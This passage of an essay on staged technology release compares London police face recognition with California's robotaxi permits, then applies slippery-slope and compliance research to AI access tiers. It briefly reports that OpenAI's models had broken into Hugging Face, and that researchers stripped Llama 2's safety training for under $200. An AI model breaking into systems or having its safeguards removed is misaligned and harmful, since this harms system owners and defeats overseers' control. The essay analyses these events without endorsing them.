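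A bill that Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would change this. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or making substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, whereas Anthropic had no such deadline to rely on in June.

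## London's police face recognition and California's robotaxis

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and the state of California each started with limited public use of an AI system and widened it over several years. The Met decided each step itself. In California, two state agencies had to approve each large expansion of driverless taxis, and one of them has twice withdrawn permission. Most AI laboratories control their own releases, as the Met does, so California gives some idea of what happens when an outside body has to approve them.

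### Ten trials and 42 alerts

Live face recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. When it finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police tried this ten times between 2016 and 2019. The sites included the Notting Hill Carnival, according to the Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel delivers recommendations for use of facial recognition* (2018).

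Two researchers at the University of Essex watched the last six trials from beginning to end. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe how they sat in the control rooms, talked to officers on the street, attended briefings and read the Met's planning documents. They analysed 42 alerts:

- Officers dismissed 16 as not credible.
- They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd.
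- They checked the identity of the remaining 22. Eight were the right person and 14 were not.

Eight out of 42 is 19%, and the trade magazine Police Professional reported that the system was 81% inaccurate (Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). That overstates the finding a little, because the four lost people were never identified and officers rejected 16 of the alerts without stopping anyone. But of the 22 people whose identity the police checked, 64% were the wrong person. Officers had compared both pictures each time and believed the match, so human review was a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

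Thompson writes that the Met attacked the findings. It had earlier seen a draft and declined the researchers' offer of a right of reply.

The Met does not seem to have stated any criteria for stopping the trials. It had planned how to measure the software's technical performance, but Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for learning whether the software was useful to the police, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. They also saw no document explaining why the Met started with live operations instead of beginning with volunteers, as the authorities in Berlin had done. The Met did run a volunteers-only test in April 2019, after the ten trials, and its evaluators said they learned little from it about real policing.

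Paul Wiles, then Biometrics Commissioner, told MPs that police tend to regard a trial as "something you try before you use it operationally". He thought a trial should end with an evidence-based decision about whether to go ahead at all. He also said the Met's methods had improved during its trials.

In January 2020 the Met announced that it would start using live face recognition in ordinary operations. Six months earlier Fussey and Murray had reported the poor match rate and warned that a court might well find the trials unlawful, since no law explicitly authorised them. The first-step view predicts that a wider release will follow a limited one in this way, even when the results are worrying. But the Met also had its own technical measurements, which it may have found more encouraging. We also don't know what it would have done without the trials. A police force this keen on the technology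 might have adopted it sooner.

### From vans to lampposts

The Met usually mounts the cameras on a marked van. In October 2025 it fixed 15 of them to street furniture in Croydon, in south London. Officers could monitor these cameras remotely, and they were to be switched on only when officers were nearby. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports that the force had made 103 arrests in 13 deployments by January 2026. The force promised an evaluation and said it had no current plans to install permanent cameras elsewhere.

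By June the Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). During the six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people scanned.

"No current plans" is not a promise, and the Met may have changed its mind because the pilot went well, as a police force that learns from a trial would. But as with the earlier trials, the Met doesn't seem to have said beforehand how many arrests would justify more cameras, or how few would lead it to remove the existing ones.

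### More cameras or new purposes

Function creep happens when a system introduced for one purpose is gradually used for others. If the Met puts up more cameras to find the same kinds of wanted people, it scans far more faces, but that is not function creep because the purpose hasn't changed. The distinction matters because evidence that a system works for one purpose may not apply to another, and people who accepted the original purpose have not necessarily accepted the new one.

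London's Metropolitan Police said in a statement published by Parikiaki (2019) that the watchlist for its final face recognition trials contained only people wanted for violent offences. By 2026 the list had about 17,000 names, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Police now also use it to check people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders. Reuters watched officers stop a man in Victoria, question him about court-imposed restrictions and let him go.

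This purpose is wider than that of the final trials, though perhaps not wider than what the Met originally intended. Its documents from the trial period already mentioned finding vulnerable people and those who might harm themselves or others, as well as supporting local operations. Function creep is hard to prove here because the Met never settled on one purpose, and a vague initial purpose leaves room for almost any later use.

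Fussey and Murray saw a smaller version of the problem during the trials. Some police records were out of date, so the software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for minor offences that were probably not serious enough to put them on the list.

In May 2026 the Met used face recognition cameras for the first time at a protest, an anti-immigration march in central London. It said it had intelligence that someone attending might be a threat to the public, and that it had placed the cameras at the approaches to the march rather than along the route. By this account, the purpose was the same as before, to find a dangerous person in a crowd. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, objected that people should not have to pass an identity check to speak freely.

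Both descriptions can be correct. The software does the same thing at a march as in a shopping street, but a shopper can avoid being scanned by shopping elsewhere, while a protester who stays away loses the chance to protest. The number of arrests at the march would not measure how many people stayed at home.

### The Met's case for expansion

AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, as saying that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology." The Met also has a budget problem and has been preparing to lose 1,700 officers and staff. Cameras that operate without a van need fewer people.

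The Met's best evidence is the roughly 2,500 arrests between the start of 2024 and May 2026, including those of people suspected of rape and other violent offences. It also says the software has become much more accurate. In the 12 months to September 2025, the Met scanned more than 3 million faces and counted 10 false alerts, about one in 300,000.

That figure isn't comparable with the 19% from the trials, because it divides the errors by all the faces scanned, while the Essex figure counts only alerts. The Met has been making about 1,000 arrests a year with the system, so it must have had at least that many correct alerts, and 10 false ones would be roughly 1% of all alerts. In the trials, at least a third of the alerts were wrong. The improvement is probably real even if the Met has undercounted its mistakes, but the figures are its own and don't include how many wanted people the system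 missed.

The claims about crime are weaker. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Rowley gave the technology some credit for a year with 97 murders, London's lowest rate on record. The Met also says crime fell by 12% in the Croydon ward with the fixed cameras. We would need to compare the ward with similar places that had no fixed cameras to know whether they caused the fall.

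Rowley also argues that the public is ready. Britain has had closed-circuit cameras for decades, he said, and "people are used to that as an idea." Critics had earlier suspected this kind of habituation, and the head of a police force is now offering it as a reason to take the next step. But ordinary security cameras recorded people without identifying them, so public acceptance of them may be a poor guide to what people think of the new ones. The Met says 85% of Londoners support live face recognition itself, while 53,000 people have signed a petition against it.

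### What critics and the court said

The main objection to police face recognition, made by Big Brother Watch, is that the police check everyone who passes without suspecting any of them, which even a perfectly accurate system would do. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, called for an immediate pause in February 2026. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), she argues that the Met lacks clear legal authority and that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. Accurate software could also have that effect, since the police choose which neighbourhoods to scan.

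Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner whom the system had wrongly identified, and Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of face recognition in the High Court. In April 2026 a judge ruled that use lawful, which removed the most immediate obstacle to expansion. The ruling doesn't show that Fussey and Murray were wrong in 2019, because they had assessed the earlier trials and the guidance that was public at the time.

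The government is now working on a legal framework for police face recognition. Big Brother Watch wants the Met to stop using the technology until Parliament has passed one, but the Met is expanding its use. Parliament will therefore be legislating about a system that police already use every week and that has led to thousands of arrests. In 2016, it could have considered the question before police had a system that a new law might take away.

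### How a robotaxi gets its permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. The CPUC has four kinds of permit, which it described when it issued the first permits that allowed companies to charge fares (California Public Utilities Commission, 2022).

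| CPUC permit | Safety driver in the car? | May charge fares? | DMV permit needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | Testing |
| Driverless Pilot | Not required | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless Deployment | Not required | Yes | Deployment |

A company can hold several of these at once, such as by offering free driverless rides in one area and paid rides with a safety driver in another. Since April 2026 the DMV has also set a minimum amount of testing. A company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one, and submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Most of the assurance has to come from the safety argument, because by the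 3/n rule 50,000 miles without a crash is still consistent with a rate as high as one every 17,000 miles.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, both got permission in February 2022 to charge for rides with a safety driver. Cruise later also began charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. In December 2022 it asked to charge for them across the whole city at any hour.

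### Cruise gains a city and loses its permits

San Francisco objected. Its transport agencies counted 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, mostly Cruise vehicles, that people had reported to the emergency line over seven months. Cruise cars had also blocked a fire engine and run over a fire hose. The city wanted the state to set measures of readiness, keep the cars out of the centre and off the streets at rush hour, and let the fleet grow only in fixed increments.

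The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) explains why this did not count as a valid protest. In 2020 the commission had decided what a company must do to charge for driverless rides, and its rules do not allow a protest that would reopen an earlier decision. Staff recorded the city's arguments as comments instead. Cruise answered the demand for gradual growth by pointing out that it had started with a limited service, thus using its limited release as an argument for a wider one.

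The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the requests from Cruise and Waymo to charge fares on 10 August 2023, by three votes to one. Commissioner John Reynolds, who believed the technology could make roads safer, said in the CPUC's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023) that the commission still lacked the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. On the learning view, the commission should have had that data before allowing the expansion.

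However, the vote to let both companies charge fares was a smaller step than it looked. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) notes that they could already run driverless cars all over San Francisco at any hour, provided the rides were free. Refusing would have left the cars on the streets, though without fares the companies would have had less reason to add more.

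That October, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Cruise then lost its DMV permits for deployment and driverless testing, less than three months after it was allowed to charge for driverless rides throughout the city.

San Francisco had mostly complained about cars that stopped in the wrong place. Those complaints were good evidence that the cars handled unusual situations badly, but they did not predict the kind of accident that made Cruise lose its permits, in which a car kept moving when it should have stopped.

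Cruise's reversal was major and lasting, whereas on the first-step view reversals should be rare and brief. The company lost its permits despite having paying customers, a large parent company and letters supporting its expansion from 39 organisations and individuals. A later California State Assembly paper lists Waymo as the only company with a driverless deployment permit.

### Waymo's growth

| Date | What changed for Waymo in California | Who decided |
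|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | CPUC, by a vote |
| March 2024 | Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula, with freeways allowed | CPUC staff, after DMV approval in January |
| May 2025 | San José and more of the Peninsula | CPUC staff, after DMV approval in March |
| November 2025 | First freeway rides, for some customers | Waymo |
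| August 2026 | San Diego, Sacramento and much of the land around the existing areas, and a new vehicle | CPUC staff, after DMV approval the previous November |
| November 2026 | Driverless cars barred from freeways | DMV |

Most of the dates come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo did not always use its permissions immediately. It was allowed to drive on freeways from March 2024 but waited 20 months, and it offered freeway rides first to customers who had signed up for new features (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025).

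Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 a week in April 2025 (eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). By August 2026 it was selling 500,000 rides a week across the United States and aiming for a million (Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion*, 2026).

It also collected the safety data that Reynolds had missed. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury. The first difference is too large to be due to chance. Waymo puts it at 47 crashes, which means its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50.

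Outsiders have checked part of this. A paper on the first 56.7 million miles passed peer review at the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, but the later figures are Waymo's own updates. Quartz (2026) adds that the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on some of the research and that Waymo reports its crashes to the federal government. Los Angeles Times journalists analysed the federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

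But Waymo takes its human benchmarks from surface streets, so the comparison says little about freeways.

### San Diego's objection

Before the August 2026 expansion, San Diego's public transport agency warned that stalled robotaxis could block its trams and buses, as they had blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco. It also worried about the effect on the taxi trade and wanted cities to have a say. CPUC staff replied, much as they had to San Francisco three years earlier, that the transport agency was trying to reopen the 2020 decision and that the DMV was responsible for road safety.

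The DMV had approved the expansion in November 2025. The following spring, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles to correct the software. Staff at the CPUC asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about major disruptions. But their task was to check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan was complete, so the road incidents did not affect the approval. When two agencies share oversight, an objector can find that neither is currently considering the issue they want to raise.

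Supporters were better organised than opponents. Twenty-nine groups and individuals wrote in favour, including associations of blind people, cyclists, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. *I feel safer around a Waymo* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one campaigner, Jessie Wolinsky, a legally blind San Franciscan who began as a tester and has taken 644 Waymo rides. She called the service "life-changing" because she can travel without a strange man at the wheel.

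The limited service thus produced advocates for a larger one, as we would expect on the first-step view. But Wolinsky had also learned something from hundreds of journeys, and regulators would be foolish to ignore it. Taxi drivers who lose work have an equally good reason to write, but an early trial gives them no benefit that would prompt them to organise sooner.

### Off the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, one day short of a year after the first freeway rides, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

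Waymo had already made corrections for the same problem before these incidents. In May it voluntarily stopped its freeway rides, changed the software and later started again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that this time the DMV must be satisfied that the cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. The department has not given Waymo a numerical target.

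The ban did not affect Waymo's service on city streets. That makes it easier to impose than suspending a whole company, because most customers can still get a ride. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the California DMV has no authority. It may have wanted to examine the problem everywhere, or to avoid explaining why it still allowed its cars on freeways in Phoenix when they were unfit for those in Los Angeles.

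### Who could say no

| | Face recognition in London | Robotaxis in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided each step | The Met | The DMV and the CPUC, when a company applied; the company chose when to use its permission |
| What evidence they required | No stated standard during the trials | For the DMV, evidence of safe driving, with a minimum test mileage since April 2026; for the CPUC, a complete plan for passenger safety |
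| Who could revoke permission | The Met itself, a court that found the use unlawful, or Parliament | The DMV or the CPUC |

The Met ran the trials, judged the results and benefited from the arrests. Tony Porter, the Surveillance Camera Commissioner during the trials, told Fussey and Murray that his code of practice covered face recognition but gave him no power to punish anyone who broke it. Critics could go to court, but that took years, and the court could rule only on whether the Met was acting lawfully, not on whether the cameras were worth having.

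California's regulators were lax about evidence when they let companies expand. The CPUC approved Cruise without the data needed to compare its cars with human drivers, and in 2026 its staff approved a plan without examining how the cars drove. The DMV was more useful once companies had expanded. It acted within days of the November incidents, while the Met's critics had to wait until 2026 for a judgment, which went against them.

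The kind of harm may explain part of the difference. Video can show that a car has driven into a construction site, and the DMV didn't have to weigh that against hundreds of arrests. A mistaken police stop may never make the news, and video can't show who stayed away from a march because of the cameras. Even an agency with the DMV's powers over police cameras would have needed a way to find out about these harms.

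## Which pressures are specific to AI and which are general

Waymo's passengers wrote to a regulator in support of more robotaxis, and DALL·E 2's first users asked OpenAI for the right to sell their pictures. Any popular product gains supporters like these. Other pressures in the cases look more specific to AI, such as the appearance of a rival model within months. To sort the pressures, it helps to ask whether each would act on any technology or policy introduced in steps, and whether it depends on a limited stage or would have acted just as strongly on a system that the developer had kept in-house.

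For the first-step view, it matters more whether the limited release created or strengthened a pressure than whether that pressure is specific to AI.

### How one decision makes another more likely

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), a law article, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. The risk depends on whether the people who decide later will draw a line between A and B, not on whether anyone could sensibly draw one. With an AI release, "you" might be a safety researcher who favours a small trial, and the other people might be the executives who choose the next step.

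Volokh's clearest mechanism is cost. In one example, a town is deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30% think the cameras cost too much.

- A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote (70% of 60%) and fails.
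- A proposal for plain cameras gets 56%, because both groups can support it.
- Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears. If face recognition adds nothing to the bill, it now passes with 60%.

In Volokh's example, voters who wanted only plain cameras help bring about the outcome they most opposed, although nobody changes their mind about surveillance. He chose this example 13 years before London's police first tried live face recognition.

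Experience also makes a scheme easier to expand. People distrust a new scheme partly because they expect early mistakes, so a modest version that works after some years of adjustment makes a larger one look safer. Supporters of the learning view recommend this gradual approach. But Volokh points out that someone who opposes the larger scheme on principle may not want the government to learn how to run it well.

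A first step can also change attitudes. People who lack the time to study a question often take the existence of a policy as some evidence that it is sound. Volokh expects this to happen most when the subject is complicated, few people feel strongly about it, and they trust the institution that made the decision, though he calls these conjectures. He adds that people like compromises. In one experiment he cites, half the participants preferred a mid-range camera to a cheap one. After the experimenters added an expensive third camera, more than two and a half times as many people chose the mid-range one as the cheap one. Similarly, relaxed filters for verified users were the most permissive option in OpenAI's cyber programme in February 2026, but by August they were the middle option, below Daybreak Red. This might make relaxed filters look more moderate than they did at first, though nobody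 has shown that it influenced any decision.

The third mechanism is that a first step can create a constituency for the next. If a legislature allows the sale of marijuana but bans advertising for it, the new industry will have the money and motive to lobby against the ban. The robotaxi companies' supporters fit this well, as do the businesses that already used Claude and did not want Anthropic to store their data.

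Some of Volokh's less familiar mechanisms fit the cases at least as closely:

- **Small changes escape notice.** Few people have time to oppose a minor step, and journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh in a series. A developer that loosens a filter for the third time will attract less attention than one that announces a dangerous model.
- **The people who backed the first step often judge its results.** They will tend to count benefits that are quick and visible and miss costs that are spread thinly. London's police, for example, counted arrests.
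- **A middle position can be too much trouble to run.** The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of obscenity law, where the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abandoning the category, partly because the test was so hard to apply. Access tiers have the same weakness, because a developer that tires of checking its customers could either open the model to everyone or close the tier.

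Volokh's article describes how slippery slopes could happen, but he says the subject "cries out for empirical research". He thinks they are unlikely where people are well informed and have settled views, and he notes that a first step can make the next one less likely. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which work by making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. Similarly, someone who warns that a limited AI release will lead to a wider one should be able to explain how.

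### Small favours and large ones

The psychologists Freedman and Fraser tested a version of the first-step idea on individuals in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They wanted to know whether people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a large one. In their first experiment, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked some of them a few questions about household soap. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the woman's cupboards and listing everything she used. Each group had 36 women.

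| What happened in the first call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| The woman answered the questions | 53% |
| She agreed to answer, but the caller did not go on to ask | 33% |
| The caller only introduced himself | 28% |
| There was no first call | 22% |

In the second experiment, they asked householders to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed when this was the first request. Among those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Among those who had instead signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47% agreed, although both the task and the cause were different. Freedman and Fraser suggested that helping once had changed how people saw themselves.

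Later reviews found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the available studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between the first request and agreement to the second, even under the best conditions. That is roughly the difference between 41% and 58% of people agreeing. On the same scale, the correlation is about 0.32 for the women who answered the questions about soap, compared with those who had no first call, and about 0.59 for the two driving signs. The effect required a request that served some social good, but did not depend on how long the experimenter waited between requests. They also did not find that a more demanding first favour works better, although it should if people infer their character from their own behaviour.

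Ferguson (2024) reports a newer analysis of how one moral act affects the next, with 217 results from 31,242 participants. A good first act led to consistent behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with a socially useful request, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.2. In studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards, people who had done something good were somewhat more likely to do something bad (0.25 standard deviations), which psychologists call moral licensing. This suggests another way caution could lead to wider release, since a company proud of a careful first stage might feel freer to take a risk at the second. None of the cases contains direct evidence of this.

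Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identifies six processes behind these results, including commitment, conformity and the wish to be consistent, and argues that the outcome depends on how they combine. Another is reactance, the resentment people feel when they think someone is pushing them, which can make them refuse the second request.

### From householders to companies

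Most of this doesn't apply well to AI companies. The women in Palo Alto were doing a stranger a favour, whereas OpenAI was selling something. The same person answered both requests, while a company may have replaced half the people involved before its next decision. And since the effect seems to require a socially useful request, we can infer little from it about a commercial launch. It might apply better to a trusted access programme, where a developer is asked to help one more hospital or government.

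Research on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it, is somewhat closer. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had business students act as executives and give research money to one of two divisions of a company. He then told them how the division had done and had them split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million, while students who had inherited the choice, or whose choice had turned out well, gave between $8 million and $10 million.

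If sunk costs drive wider releases, developers would be most determined to continue after a bad trial, especially if the executives who approved it are still in charge. OpenAI's wish to complete GPT-2's staged release as a test case partly fits this pattern. But OpenAI also cut the Voice Engine preview after setting prices, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it. A company can recover from a sunk cost more easily when it has other products to sell.

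The best evidence about organisations concerns normalisation of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in January 1986, killing seven people. The engineers had expected no damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. When some seals came back scorched from early flights, they investigated, concluded that the damage was within a margin of safety, and flew again. Each safe return then supported a slightly looser standard. On Vaughan's account, the engineers were following the rules, but the rules had gradually loosened.

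Her account suggests checking whether a developer responds to a surprising result by changing the system or by changing the standard. But most of the developers in these cases never published a standard, so nobody can show that it changed. When Anthropic first expanded Claude in Chrome without reporting a new attack rate, that could have been normalisation of deviance, or the company could have had unpublished results that satisfied it. OpenAI did publish rules for dangerous models and later relaxed one of them, but not in response to a surprising result, since no model had yet reached the level in question. The clearest case of the opposite of normalisation of deviance is California's decision to take Waymo off the freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt.

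### When a pilot is an option

Economists describe a first step more favourably. A pilot can be like a financial option, in which a small payment now buys the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) applies this idea to a business that can adopt an AI system now, run a pilot first, or wait.

In the model, the yearly value of the system is the business's skill in using AI multiplied by the quality of the AI available. Waiting costs nothing and lets the business see how good next year's AI is. A pilot costs p and brings in no revenue, but it raises the business's skill and still leaves it free to go no further. A pilot is therefore better than waiting exactly when the extra skill is worth more than p, and uncertainty is not by itself a reason to run one.

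In an invented example, full adoption costs 12, and next year's AI will have a quality of either 4 or 16, with equal chances. A business with a skill of 1 that waits will adopt only in the good case, for a gain of 1 × 16 − 12 = 4, so waiting is worth 2 on average. If a pilot raises its skill to 1.5, the gain in the good case is 1.5 × 16 − 12 = 12, and the average is 6. The business should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 for the pilot.

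If customers or managers will not let the business stop once the pilot has begun, it adopts even in the bad case and loses 6. The average then falls from 6 to 3, and the pilot is worth at most 1. Three quarters of the pilot's value came from being able to stop. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who modelled a regulator's trial, reached much the same conclusion about withdrawal.

Drawing on earlier work by Adner and Levinthal, Tewari warns that a decision made in stages is not automatically an option. It needs a credible right to continue or stop, a limit on what the first stage can lose, and a real decision at the end. Voice Engine seems to have met all three conditions, since OpenAI left open whether it would deploy the technology at scale. A staged release of weights does not limit the first stage's losses, because the developer cannot recall the first model. When a company announces the public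 launch date along with the preview, it has little left to decide.

The model describes businesses that buy AI, and it leaves out competition, which an AI laboratory could hardly ignore. Tewari also works at a venture capital firm. But one of the paper's results is relevant to demand. If a business expects much better AI soon and could not add the improvements to its current installation, faster progress gives it a reason to delay full adoption and keep experimenting. Rapid progress at the laboratories may therefore reduce some of the pressure on them to widen their releases.

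### Four pressures that look peculiar to AI

Four pressures in the cases seem to come from the way AI works. Drugs, ordinary software and encryption provide a check on each.

**Another user costs little.** Training a model is expensive, but serving another customer costs a tiny fraction of that sum, so developers have a lasting reason to find more customers. The same incentive exists outside AI. A pill can cost far more to develop than to make, and another copy of a word processor or an encryption program costs almost nothing. A hosted model is more expensive to share than other software because every answer takes computing power. With open weights, whoever runs the model pays for that computing power.

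**Substitutes arrive within months.** Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated an average lag of about three months. These figures are for general ability, and a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or more slowly. Axios reported in June 2026 that Chinese systems had caught up on cybersecurity, but gave no lag in months. It also reported that customers trying to cut their bills had moved to open Chinese models, which held several of the top places for usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. A substitute can therefore attract users through a lower price as well as through equal ability.

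Closed rivals can catch up nearly as quickly. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

An attacker with several routes to a capability can get it quickly even if each route is slow. In Commey's model, an attacker uses whichever route opens first. If theft, resold access and a foreign release would each take three years on average, and each is equally likely to happen at any time, the first will take one year on average. The model also allows for defenders who find substitutes more slowly than attackers do. An open substitute may also have almost no safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

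Drugs take much longer to match than AI systems, because a rival usually needs years to develop an equivalent, and patents and approval rules delay exact copies. But encryption spread at least as easily as AI does. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, although Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had been circulating abroad since 1991, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. So fast substitution is common among technologies that consist of information. It is more surprising in AI, because rivals catch up even though training a frontier model costs far more than writing an encryption program.

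**Every tier uses the same model.** Anthropic can widen access to the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 just by adjusting a filter. Software companies do something similar when they sell one program in basic and professional editions. In the 1990s, they sold American browsers abroad with shorter encryption keys than those sold at home. Pharmacies similarly sell some painkillers without a prescription in small doses but require one for large doses.

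AI filters are less exact than licence keys, which either unlock a function or leave it locked. A filter has to infer from the wording of a request whether someone means to repair a program or attack it, so it will refuse some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. Every mistaken refusal gives a legitimate user a reason to ask for a looser filter. This pressure seems stronger in AI than in the other three, and it lasts as long as the filters are imprecise.

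OpenAI's Red tier and Anthropic's verification programme both give customers they have already approved newer and better models. Other software is updated too, but an update to a spreadsheet seldom gives it a dangerous ability that nobody had when the customer signed up. Under the American encryption rules, a longer key could require a new export licence. A doctor's licence covers drugs that come out later, but a regulator reviews each new drug before anyone may prescribe it.

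This is the strongest candidate for a pressure specific to AI, although it depends on a choice that developers could make differently. Toh and Jain would attach the tier to the system instead of the customer. They would rate each system on capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would set the tier. A successor that crossed a threshold would move up a tier, and its users would have to qualify again. Greater autonomy could have the same effect, even if the system were no more capable. On their scale, an agent that stops for human approval ranks below one that works alone for long periods, so Anthropic's decision to let Claude in Chrome act without approval for each step might have triggered a review. They propose that a regulator or standards body run the scheme, which nobody has tested.

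The two questions from the start of this section now give four groups.

| | Depends on a limited stage | Would act without one |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | Systems and experience left over from the first step; early users who want more; each release as the baseline for the next; commitment to an announced plan | Revenue; competition; demand from people who have only heard about the product |
| **Stronger in AI** | Imprecise filters on a model that the developer already hosts; successors inside an approved tier | Substitutes within months |

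A few pressures fit both views. People can get used to image generators by using a rival's, so habituation does not always depend on a preview. Revenue can also have more influence once a company has learned from a preview what customers will pay. Still, most of the support for the first-step view comes from general pressures, and the most important pressure that is stronger in AI, quick substitution, belongs to the outside-pressure view.

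### What holds widening back

A shortage of computing capacity is the most obvious restraint on wider release. Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 because of it, and the White House gave it as one reason for opposing more Mythos partners. But a shortage only delays a release that the company wants, until the company has bought enough chips. It can also lead the company to favour customers who pay more over those who would do more good.

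The effect of liability is harder to observe, because companies rarely say that they limited a release for fear of being sued. Liability probably helped keep Voice Engine restricted. Legal pressure can also favor wider access, as when a customer sued to get Fable 5 back after the government took it offline.

Incidents don't always stop a release from widening. Cruise lost its permits after its car dragged a pedestrian, but OpenAI gave its Red customers a more permissive model only weeks after its own models had broken into Hugging Face. One difference is that someone outside Cruise had the power to stop it. Drug approval shows how strong this restraint can be. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, even though their makers have spent heavily, patients often plead for access, and all the pressures Volokh describes should apply. Many of these drugs fail because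 they don't work well enough, which is seldom the problem with an AI model in high demand. But a company that must convince a regulator before each step can't proceed on its own decision alone.

The last restraint is a host's ability to withdraw access, but this also lets the host take more risk at first. An executive who would never approve an irreversible release may agree to a reversible one, and then find that reversing it would anger many customers.

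Volokh's remedy for a similar problem is a firm limit set in advance. He describes voters who would accept gun registration but vote against it because they fear it will lead to confiscation, so a compromise most people want fails. A constitutional right to own a gun could make the compromise possible by ruling out confiscation. Similarly, a published rule that stops a release at a stated failure rate could make it easier for cautious people to agree to a trial. The rule would have to bind the company even when it was inconvenient, and most of the developers in these cases have kept the decision about whether to stop for themselves.

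### The pressures in each case

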